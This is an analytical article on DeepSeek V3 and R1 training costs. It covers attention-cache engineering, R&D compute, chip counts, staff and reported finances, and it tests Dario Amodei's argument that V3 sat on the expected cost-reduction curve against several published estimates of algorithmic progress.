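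Each layer of V3 runs 128 attention operations, called heads, in parallel. With standard attention, the model would have to store keys and values totaling 32,768 numbers for each token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, and adds 64 numbers that record the token's position. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this comes to 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give figures of 328 kilobytes for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

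This did little to reduce the $5.6 million, because in pre-training the model processes all tokens of a passage together and does not need the cache. R1's training could benefit, though, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own answers.

Latent attention also increases the arithmetic needed to generate text. According to Epoch AI, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, whereas for Llama 3 70B this happens at around 50,000. The V2 paper reported that latent attention produces better models than other ways of shrinking the cache, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

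The V2 paper reports a cache 93.3% smaller than DeepSeek 67B's, a cut that many articles credit to latent attention. DeepSeek 67B already saved cache memory by having groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so the figure does not compare latent attention with standard attention.

Latent attention accounts for only part of the 93.3% reduction in cache size. The older model's cache took about 389 kilobytes per token. V2 has 60 layers, so at the same 16-bit precision its cache would take 69 kilobytes, which is 82% less. DeepSeek achieved the rest of the reduction by storing V2's cache at an average of about six bits per number, which shrank it to 26 kilobytes.

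### Which of the methods were new

DualPipe was new with V3, though it built on earlier schedules. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Its small scaling groups and workaround for the chips' imprecise addition went beyond common practice, though Nvidia had already announced that its next generation of chips would support small scaling groups directly.

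DeepSeek had developed other methods itself and published them before December 2024. It described its design with many small experts and one shared expert in January, latent attention in May and load balancing by bias in August. V3 was its first large model to balance load this way. Anyone who had read these papers could have anticipated much of V3, and Epoch AI likewise wrote that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients of R1's success gradually during 2024.

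The largest saving came from sparse mixtures of experts, the technique with the longest history outside DeepSeek. Google researchers described them in 2017 and had built very large language models with them by 2021. Multi-token prediction came from researchers at Meta, and DeepSeek modified their version. Nvidia and Microsoft had both published methods for 8-bit training.

This evidence shows only who published first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they train their best models, so they may already have been using equivalents of DeepSeek's methods, or better ones. The evidence also doesn't show whether the methods together made V3 cheaper than the usual yearly fall in costs would predict.

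### What changed with V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek's 2026 models keep the sparse design and are more efficient mainly on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Both still use bias terms to balance the load across their experts, and both still predict two tokens ahead.

The main change is in attention. Some layers merge the cached entries of every four tokens into one and then consult only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge the entries of every 128 tokens. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, a later model of the same size as V3. DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips.

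Pre-training also became more efficient. By the rule of six, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of what V3 had taken. Before post-training, it still beat V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, though not on all the programming and mathematics ones. V4-Pro took about three times as much computing as V3. Sparsity also caused more trouble at this scale. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version while training V3, but V4's loss sometimes jumped, which the company traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It limited those values and, after a jump, rolled training back a short way and temporarily used slightly older weights to choose experts.

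V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, but only 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, because most input passes through only the first half of the layers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's and nearly 80 times less than V3's. DeepSeek designed the model for agents, programs that carry out long tasks and repeatedly reread a growing record of their work. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that charges for reusing cached text are often a large share of agents' costs.

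DeepSeek no longer uses multi-token prediction in pre-training for V4.1-Flash. After pre-training, it trained a separate component to guess upcoming tokens, leaving the main model unchanged. The guesses make the model write faster but no longer help it learn.

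## Experiments, chips and staff left out of the figure

DeepSeek's engineering explains how one training run could cost so little. But the company also had to run experiments, acquire chips and employ researchers before it could start that run. When people argued about the total in early 2025, they often mixed up four different costs:

1. The rental cost of the final training run. It comes to $5.576 million for V3, or $5.87 million with R1's additional training.
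2. R&D compute. This is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data (training examples that other models write), models it never releases and the final runs.
3. Chip purchases, or server capital spending. A company pays for its servers once and then uses them for years, on many models and often on other work as well.
4. The whole company's spending. This adds staff, the computing that serves users, and everything else.

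The rental cost of the run is what someone would need to know to repeat V3's training from a finished recipe, but to build another DeepSeek they would need to know the cost of the experiments, chips and staff. Adding all four together would count part of the chips' cost twice, because a rental price already includes a share of their purchase price.

R&D compute tends to be the largest part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI collected figures for Anthropic and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. R&D compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first six months.

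### GPT-4 for $40 million or $800 million

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy. They estimated the cost of the final training run at $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that AI chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. They estimated the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, failed attempts and later fine-tuning, at $90 million.

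Staff cost nearly as much as hardware in some cases. Cottier and colleagues attributed 29–49% of the development cost of GPT-4 and three other large models to research staff, including equity, 47–64% to hardware and only 2–6% to energy. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was within that range, the model cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. The staff estimates are rough. GPT-4's report lists 284 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model.

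| What the GPT-4 figure covers | Cost | Compared with V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: lost hardware value and energy | $40 million | 7 times |
| Hardware for the whole development | $90 million | 16 times |
| Hardware, staff and energy for the whole development | $140–190 million | 25–34 times |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 143 times |

V3's cost is the same in every row, but it looks anywhere from 7 to 143 times cheaper than GPT-4, depending on which GPT-4 cost is used. Comparing different kinds of cost can also make DeepSeek look like the bigger spender. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, 40 times the cost of GPT-4's final training run.

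DeepSeek priced its GPU-hours at a rental rate, so the fairest comparison uses a rental price for GPT-4 too. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices produced cost estimates about twice as high, on average, as their own method. That would put GPT-4's final run at around $80 million, or 14 times the cost of V3's. This ratio still doesn't account for the 21 months between the two models, during which training became cheaper for everyone.

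The estimates also cast doubt on the usual comparison with Sam Altman's remark that training GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. If Cottier and colleagues are roughly right, the final run alone cost less than that, while the model's whole development cost more. Altman may therefore have been including experiments and staff.

### What the experiments may have cost

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the research institute Ai2, tried to estimate the cost of the experiments missing from V3's reported figure soon after the model's release. In the Interconnects article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, he explained that developers usually test ideas in thousands of runs on small models, typically with one to seven billion parameters, and try only the promising ones at larger sizes, where a failure is expensive. He thought V3's pre-training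 experiments had probably taken two to four times as much computing as the reported run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Lambert's estimate was a guess informed by relevant experience. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the post-training recipe for Tülu 3. A table like DeepSeek's would count only the last of those models. His range for V3 also leaves out other projects that contributed to it, such as the early R1 model that generated some of V3's training examples.

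Cottier and colleagues had used a similar range for their four models. They assumed that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, based on what developers had disclosed about a few earlier models, including GPT-3. That range would put the total for V3 and R1 together at $7 million to $23 million.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai later provided better evidence. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) took each company's spending on R&D compute from its listing documents and estimated the cost of its final runs from the size of the models it had released. They allowed for a three-month delay between spending and release, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

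If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply the totals in the last column:

| Company | R&D compute spending over one year | Share spent on final runs | Total implied for V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $26 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $48 million |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $61 million |

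These totals are higher than those from Lambert's and Cottier's multipliers, partly because they cover more. Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on computing for research, including work that never leads to a product, while Lambert estimated only the experiments behind one model's pre-training.

The range of $26 million to $61 million is illustrative, and the true figure could easily fall outside it. Three companies are a very small sample, and their shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%. Z.ai's total includes the computing it rented for research but not the hardware it owned, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%.

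DeepSeek may also have divided its computing differently. A company that follows others can skip some experiments, which would raise the share of compute it uses for final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not. DeepSeek also developed V2 and V2.5 in this period, so its total R&D compute must have been higher than what went into V3 and R1.

DeepSeek's own cluster provides another check on the range. Renting its 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, and V3 used them for only 57 days. If DeepSeek used this cluster for research for the rest of the year and had no others, its R&D compute would fall in the middle of the range. But the size of the missing R&D bill depends largely on how many chips DeepSeek had. If it had many more chips for research, the range is far too low. Renting 10,000 H800s at the same rate, for example, would cost $175 million a year.

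### Fifty thousand Hopper chips

The best-known estimate comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who wrote on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. Their total included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the other 30,000 were presumably H20s, and DeepSeek had many more on order. Patel and colleagues also corrected some news reports that had described all 50,000 chips as H100s.

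SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. It was more confident that the hardware had cost at least $500 million. It referred readers to its Accelerator Model for the details, so outsiders cannot easily retrace the calculation.

The $1.6 billion price is consistent with the estimate of 50,000 chips. It works out to $32,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server. Lambert puts the market price of an H100 at about $30,000, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, or about $49,000 per H100. An average of $32,000 is therefore plausible if most of the chips were cheaper H20s. But this calculation tests only the price, and the disputed part of the estimate is the number of chips.

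The $944 million operating cost looks too high for a single year. According to Interconnects, electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 A100s or H100s costs over $10 million a year. Even for five such clusters, electricity would cost something like $50 million. The $944 million probably covers several years and includes expenses besides electricity.

Neither sum is the cost of V3, although people sometimes used them that way. High-Flyer and DeepSeek used their shared chips for trading and for serving users as well as for research and training. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 0.6% of what 50,000 chips can provide in a year. The chips can also be used for later models, so V3's cost should not include their full purchase price. The estimate does indicate how much money a company might need before it can do this kind of research.

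Lambert also thought DeepSeek spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing, and closer to $500 million on running the whole company, though he admitted that he didn't know whether it owned or rented its chips. He priced the hardware at over $1 billion by applying the cost of H100s to estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents". But an A100 does only about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so 50,000 A100 equivalents would be roughly 16,000 H100s, which would cost about $500 million.

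### Who says DeepSeek has H100s

US rules have barred Nvidia from exporting H100s and A100s to China since October 2022, so the 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate raise a legal question too. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the rules took effect. According to CTV News, Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

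DeepSeek reports using only H800s to train V3 and R1 themselves. It first acknowledged that it also owns A100s in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. High-Flyer was buying A100s before the export rules, so owning them does not mean that DeepSeek broke those rules.

The officials published no count and no evidence. Nvidia had an interest in denying that its restricted chips had reached China, and it may not know what every buyer did with them. Both statements could be true, because a company can have access to chips without using them for its published models, and "access" might include renting chips in another country.

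The dispute matters a good deal for judging the export rules but little for V3's $5.6 million figure. Secretly using H100s, which have faster connections, would have shortened the run somewhat, but it would not have made the reported cost tens of millions of dollars too low. Additional H100s would matter much more for the R&D compute and chip purchases that DeepSeek never published.

### Researchers' salaries

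The V3 technical report lists 139 technical authors, according to Interconnects, and SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025. Lambert thought employing them could easily cost more than $10 million a year, but $10 million is only about $70,000 each. Cottier and colleagues used median pay of $330,000 a year, including shares, for American AI researchers. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $50 million a year.

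DeepSeek probably paid most of its staff less than that, though Patel and colleagues mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even the low estimate is nearly twice the rental cost of V3's final run. Patel and colleagues also write that multi-head latent attention took a team several months to develop. V2 already used it, so DeepSeek had paid for that work before V3.

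### What DeepSeek's reported finances add

For a year and a half, outsiders had only estimates of what DeepSeek spent. In late August 2026, the American technology news site The Information published some of the company's financial data. Its article *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of the figures. The fullest account in Chinese, 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, also gives DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure, which covers renting servers and buying chips and other computing equipment.

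| In millions of yuan | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 | 475 |
| Net loss | 935 | 715 |
| Costs, as revenue plus net loss | about 980 | about 1,190 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | about 1,200 | about 11,000 |

The row for costs is a rough calculation. If DeepSeek also had other income, such as interest, its true costs were higher.

In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure, yet its total costs were only about 1.2 billion. Companies normally spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so most of the 11 billion cannot have counted toward the loss yet. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) likewise warns against calculating DeepSeek's loss from its revenue and infrastructure spending. DeepSeek's spending in those months could be given as $1.6 billion or $180 million, depending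 on whether chip purchases are counted at once or over time.

The $1.6 billion happens to match SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's servers but does not confirm that estimate. The estimate covered hardware DeepSeek had or had ordered by January 2025, while DeepSeek spent this money at least a year later. The summary above *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) mistakenly puts the 11 billion yuan in 2025, although the article itself gives the right year.

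DeepSeek's 2025 spending of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) cannot confirm or refute the estimate either, because chips bought in 2023 would not appear in it, whether the company owned 5,000 or 50,000. High-Flyer may also have bought many of the chips, in which case they might never appear in DeepSeek's accounts.

Still, the figures cast some doubt on the higher estimates. At SemiAnalysis's average of $32,000 per chip, $170 million would buy only about 5,000 chips, with nothing left for renting servers. If many of the 50,000 chips were still on order in January 2025, DeepSeek never received most of them, they cost much less than that average, or someone else paid.

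The loss is harder still to reconcile with $1.6 billion of servers. If DeepSeek owned them and spread their price evenly over five years, they would add $320 million a year to its costs, but its total costs in 2025 were only about $136 million. Most likely, either High-Flyer carried most of the hardware on its own books or DeepSeek had considerably fewer chips than SemiAnalysis thought. Lambert's figure of $500 million a year also looks too high for 2025, unless High-Flyer was paying for much of DeepSeek's computing.

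The financial data should also be treated with caution, because DeepSeek has not confirmed them and they fit poorly with another report. In mid-July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $400 million to $500 million, or at least $33 million a month. If DeepSeek earned that much in both June and July, only about $4 million of the $70.7 million reported for January to July would be left for the first five months. The annualised figure may reflect an unusually good few weeks, but the discrepancy still needs explaining.

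Taken at face value, the data still support part of the claim that DeepSeek did cheaply what had cost American companies billions. DeepSeek's company-wide costs were about $136 million in 2025. Anthropic's were about 70 times as high, at about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI, which relied on Anthropic's projections from near the end of that year. DeepSeek also spent less than MiniMax, which spent $314 million in nine months, and Z.ai, which spent $312 million in six. High-Flyer's help could account for some of DeepSeek's lower costs, and Anthropic was serving far more paying customers.

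But $136 million is 23 times the combined cost of the V3 and R1 training runs. Although DeepSeek was frugal by industry standards, it still needed far more than $6 million a year.

### The end of the small budget

DeepSeek spent about nine times as much on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Only a tiny part of this can have paid for final training runs. V4-Pro, its largest model that spring, took about three times as much computing to pre-train as V3. At V3's price per operation, that would cost roughly $16 million, or 1% of the infrastructure spending. Much of the rest probably went on hardware that DeepSeek will use for years, for research and for serving a growing number of users.

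The company also had more people to pay. 黄 reports that it had about 300 staff, twice SemiAnalysis's figure from early 2025, and that a single team had advertised around 150 more jobs.

The two funding rounds of 2026 gave DeepSeek the money for this growth. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that the October round raised nearly twice its target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts that round at nearly $16 billion and lists large Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions among the buyers.

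DeepSeek has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed. A similar disclosure from DeepSeek would replace much of the guesswork about its recent spending, and might show how many chips the company owns and how many it has been borrowing from High-Flyer.

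## Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the expected fall in costs

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year because developers keep finding better methods and data. V3 came out months after the American models that people compared it with, so it should have cost less to train. It was remarkably cheap only if it cost even less than expected from this usual yearly fall, the cost-reduction curve.

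Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek was not ahead of the expected fall in costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), published within a week of the crash in Nvidia's share price, he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei had reasons to make V3 look ordinary, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was writing to defend US export controls on chips. But he explained his reasoning in enough detail for others to check much of it.

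### Amodei's calculation

Models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A training method twice as efficient would halve these costs, so the 40% model would cost $5 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, and that most make training about 1.2 times as efficient, some about 2 times and a rare few about 10 times.

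Companies put the savings into better models rather than spending less. The computing used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Amodei then applied this to V3:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were up to a year old, so a model as good as these should now cost three to four times less.
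3. V3 was weaker than they were by a factor of about 2. In other words, with the same methods, a developer would need only half as much computing to reach V3's level as to reach theirs.
4. Four times two is eight, so it would be normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than they did.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek's $6 million was therefore on trend at best.

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders could not verify how many tokens DeepSeek had used. He called the factor of 2 "quite generous" to V3, meaning he thought the real difference was larger.

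The factor of eight is higher than the dates in his essay support. He wrote that Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, a gap he put at seven to ten months. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this for V3's lower quality gives a normal saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared V3 with models trained "half a year to a year ago". Half a year gives only a factor of 2 before the adjustment for quality.

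There was no established yearly trend to compare R1 with, because training models to reason was still new. Amodei wrote that at this early stage, spending $1 million on this training instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could build a reasoning model cheaply if they already had a strong base model.

### The same formula with other numbers

Amodei's argument about V3 comes down to one formula:

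expected cost = earlier cost ÷ (yearly rate^years × quality discount)

The earlier cost is the cost of training the older model, and the yearly rate is the factor by which costs fall each year. The quality discount is 1 if the new model is as good as the old one, and higher if it is worse.

Suppose that Sonnet cost $30 million and that nine months passed between the two training runs. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by 4^0.75, or about 2.8 times, in nine months. If we also halve the expected cost because V3 was not as good as Sonnet, V3 should have cost $30 million ÷ (2.8 × 2), or $5.3 million. Its reported cost was $5.6 million, almost exactly on trend. But if costs fall only threefold a year and V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected cost is about $13 million, and V3 was well ahead of the trend.

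| Sonnet's cost | Yearly fall | Months between | Quality discount | Expected cost of V3 | V3's actual cost as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4x | 9 | 2 | $3.5 million | 158% |
| $30 million | 4x | 12 | 2 | $3.8 million | 149% |
| $30 million | 4x | 9 | 2 | $5.3 million | 105% |
| $40 million | 4x | 9 | 2 | $7.1 million | 79% |
| $30 million | 4x | 9 | 1 | $10.6 million | 53% |
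| $30 million | 3x | 9 | 1 | $13.2 million | 42% |

None of these cases is far-fetched, yet V3 comes out anywhere from 58% more expensive than expected to 58% cheaper. Much of the spread comes from the assumptions about Sonnet's exact cost and the quality discount, and nobody outside Anthropic can check Amodei's figures for either.

### What Sonnet cost and how much better it was

If we apply Amodei's rate and discount over a gap of nine months, V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $31.5 million. V3 was ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than that, and behind if it cost less. The figure given for Sonnet, "a few $10M's", is too imprecise to show which.

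Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said he had not seen these details about Sonnet anywhere else. Patel and colleagues also put Sonnet's cost in the tens of millions, but they cite Amodei elsewhere in their article and may have got the figure from him. Amodei did not say how Anthropic calculated the cost. DeepSeek based its figure on rental prices. If Anthropic counted only hardware wear and electricity, Sonnet would have cost about twice as much at rental prices, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, and V3 would look much better in comparison.

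The quality discount matters even more. Without it, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost about $16 million. Almost any reading of "a few" tens of millions is higher than that, which would put V3 ahead of the trend.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how reliable a factor-of-2 discount can be. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. It also uses several sizes of Meta's Llama models to estimate how the score rises with training compute. Its central estimate implies that doubling the compute adds about 0.12 points, so Amodei's discount is equivalent to about 0.12 points on this scale.

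GPT-4o scores 1.77, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 1.81, and the improved version that Anthropic released under the same name in October scores 1.97. The 0.16-point gain between the two Claude versions is equivalent to using about 2.6 times as much compute. Amodei did not say which version he meant. His dates fit the June version, but anyone testing Claude against V3 in January 2025 would probably have used the October one. If his cost and dates refer to the June version but he judged quality by the October one, the mismatch could account for his whole discount.

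The choice of tests could also explain it. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks that AI companies report with their scores on benchmarks the companies leave out. On average, models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Amodei based his view partly on Anthropic's internal tests. These may well be better than public tests, especially for practical programming, where he said Sonnet was much stronger, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

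### How fast training costs usually fall

Outsiders have studied the yearly rate much more closely but disagree about it. Most measure training compute in FLOP instead of dollars. That suits this comparison, because DeepSeek used the same generation of chips as many American companies and could not have saved much through newer hardware.

Amodei described his fourfold rate as a guess. He also quoted a rate of 1.68x a year from a paper his team published in 2020, probably Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which is about image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Amodei thought progress had probably become much faster since then. Image classifiers are also a poor guide to language models.

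The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth in efficiency up to nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, but takes it from a 2024 study, so it is hardly separate evidence.

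In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period to find out where the gains had come from. Together, these inventions made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the type of network language models used before transformers. Even with generous allowances for the methods they did not test, the total stayed below 100x, far less than the gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023 that a fall of 2.8x a year implies.

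Much of the difference depends on the size of the training run, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew as the researchers used more compute. When they extrapolated this advantage to the large training runs of 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

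Leading developers had made both changes well before 2024. If the study is right, the historical average includes two large gains that nobody could make again between Sonnet and V3. Nine months of ordinary progress might then have lowered costs by less than the average suggests, which would make V3 more impressive. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up, puts progress at only about 1.6x a year when training data and model size stay the same.

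The study also shows that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues took mixtures of experts to be about twice as efficient as dense transformers. Compared with an LSTM, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models seems to become 63% more efficient every year, but compared with a dense transformer, the same models remain twice as efficient throughout. V3's sparse design could therefore have given it an advantage over Sonnet only if Sonnet was dense or less sparse, and Anthropic has not said whether it was.

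A serious weakness of this evidence is that the largest experiments used less than a millionth of V3's compute, so the results for large models depend on a very long extrapolation. The study also did not test improvements in data or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests this may be because developers expected their compute to keep growing and looked for methods suited to large models. A company with fewer chips might have looked for different savings.

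Studies of more recent models tend to find faster progress. Ho and colleagues estimated from models released since 2023 that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Other methods in the same paper gave central estimates from 2.7x to 20x. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found the highest rates. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median fall in compute was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x.

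Epoch AI's February 2026 review gave a best guess that efficiency improves 10x a year, with a probable range of 2x to 50x. Its author found this rate puzzling. V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so 10x a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are not that different in design. He suggested that better training data accounts for most of the improvement. Such data can include text written by stronger models, and the usual figures for training compute then leave out the compute used for those models.

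Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a much lower rate, about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

The next table applies the central estimates to the same case, in which Sonnet cost $30 million and V3 followed nine months later:

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Expected cost if V3 was as good as Sonnet | Expected cost with a discount of 2 |
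|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | $20 million | $10 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | $17 million | $8.6 million |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8x | $14 million | $6.9 million |
| Amodei | 4x | $10.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | $7.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Epoch AI | 10x | $5.3 million | $2.7 million |
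| Scher, median | 16x | $3.8 million | $1.9 million |

At $5.6 million, V3 cost less than the trend predicted in all four rows with rates below Amodei's, even with his discount. At 16x a year, it cost more than predicted, even if it was as good as Sonnet. Amodei's "on-trend at best" is therefore less certain than it sounds. In this example, it holds if his discount is right and costs fall at least about fourfold a year, or at least about tenfold without the discount. But even with the slowest rate and no discount, as in the first row, V3 cost only about 3.6 times less than expected, which leaves little room for a revolution.

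There is a good argument for using one of the higher rates. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is usually faster, because followers know the goal is possible, can often read how others got there, and can train on the outputs of existing models. DeepSeek was catching up with Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a catch-up rate suits V3 better than an average that also includes frontier progress.

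The catch-up rates are the least certain. Scher's estimates range from 2x to about 30,000x a year depending on the level of ability, and some are based on only two or three models. They also come largely from models released after V3, many of which had the kind of reasoning training that R1 made popular. A developer in December 2024 could not have expected costs to fall at these rates, which partly reflect what DeepSeek and its imitators did later.

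### Why falling prices are weaker evidence

Amodei pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much per token. He considered this a bigger reduction than DeepSeek had achieved with V3. But he was comparing a fall in the price of using models with a fall in the cost of training them.

Token prices can fall even if training costs do not. A developer can accept a smaller profit or run its models on better chips. It can also spend more on training a smaller model to match a larger one's ability, which makes each answer cheaper to produce.

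These other causes have a large effect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The researchers then looked only at open-weight models, because any company can offer these and competition should keep their prices near cost. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of only about 3 a year, which is their estimate of how quickly models became more efficient to use.

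This does not confirm the training figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known rates. Costs halve every 8 months according to the estimate of training compute for 2012 to 2023, every 6 months according to Amodei's guess, and every 7½ months according to the 3x a year from *The Price of Progress*. The three rates are close, but Amodei's is not a measurement and the other two measure different things. Tadepalli's pooled rate has a similar problem, because its main component comes from the prices of open models and the other three come from training.

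### The case for DeepSeek

Calling V3 "on trend" can also make it sound easier than it was. Training costs fall because people find ways to reduce them, and a company that keeps up when costs are falling fourfold a year is doing very well.

Meta did not keep up, though it had more chips than DeepSeek and faced no export rules. It released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, eight months before V3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, a developer in December should have been able to match that model with 40% of its compute. V3 used about 50%, by Epoch AI's estimate, but performed much better. V3's efficiency advantage over Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many GPU-hours, was far larger than any of the usual yearly rates would predict.

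Amodei's argument implies that the best American companies could have trained a model like V3 for about the same money, but none of them had shown this publicly. Anyone could download V3, confirm its size and test it, whereas Amodei was asking readers to trust a competitor's rounded cost figure and private tests. He conceded that DeepSeek's innovations were "genuine and impressive" and that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese. Patel and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek had been the first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

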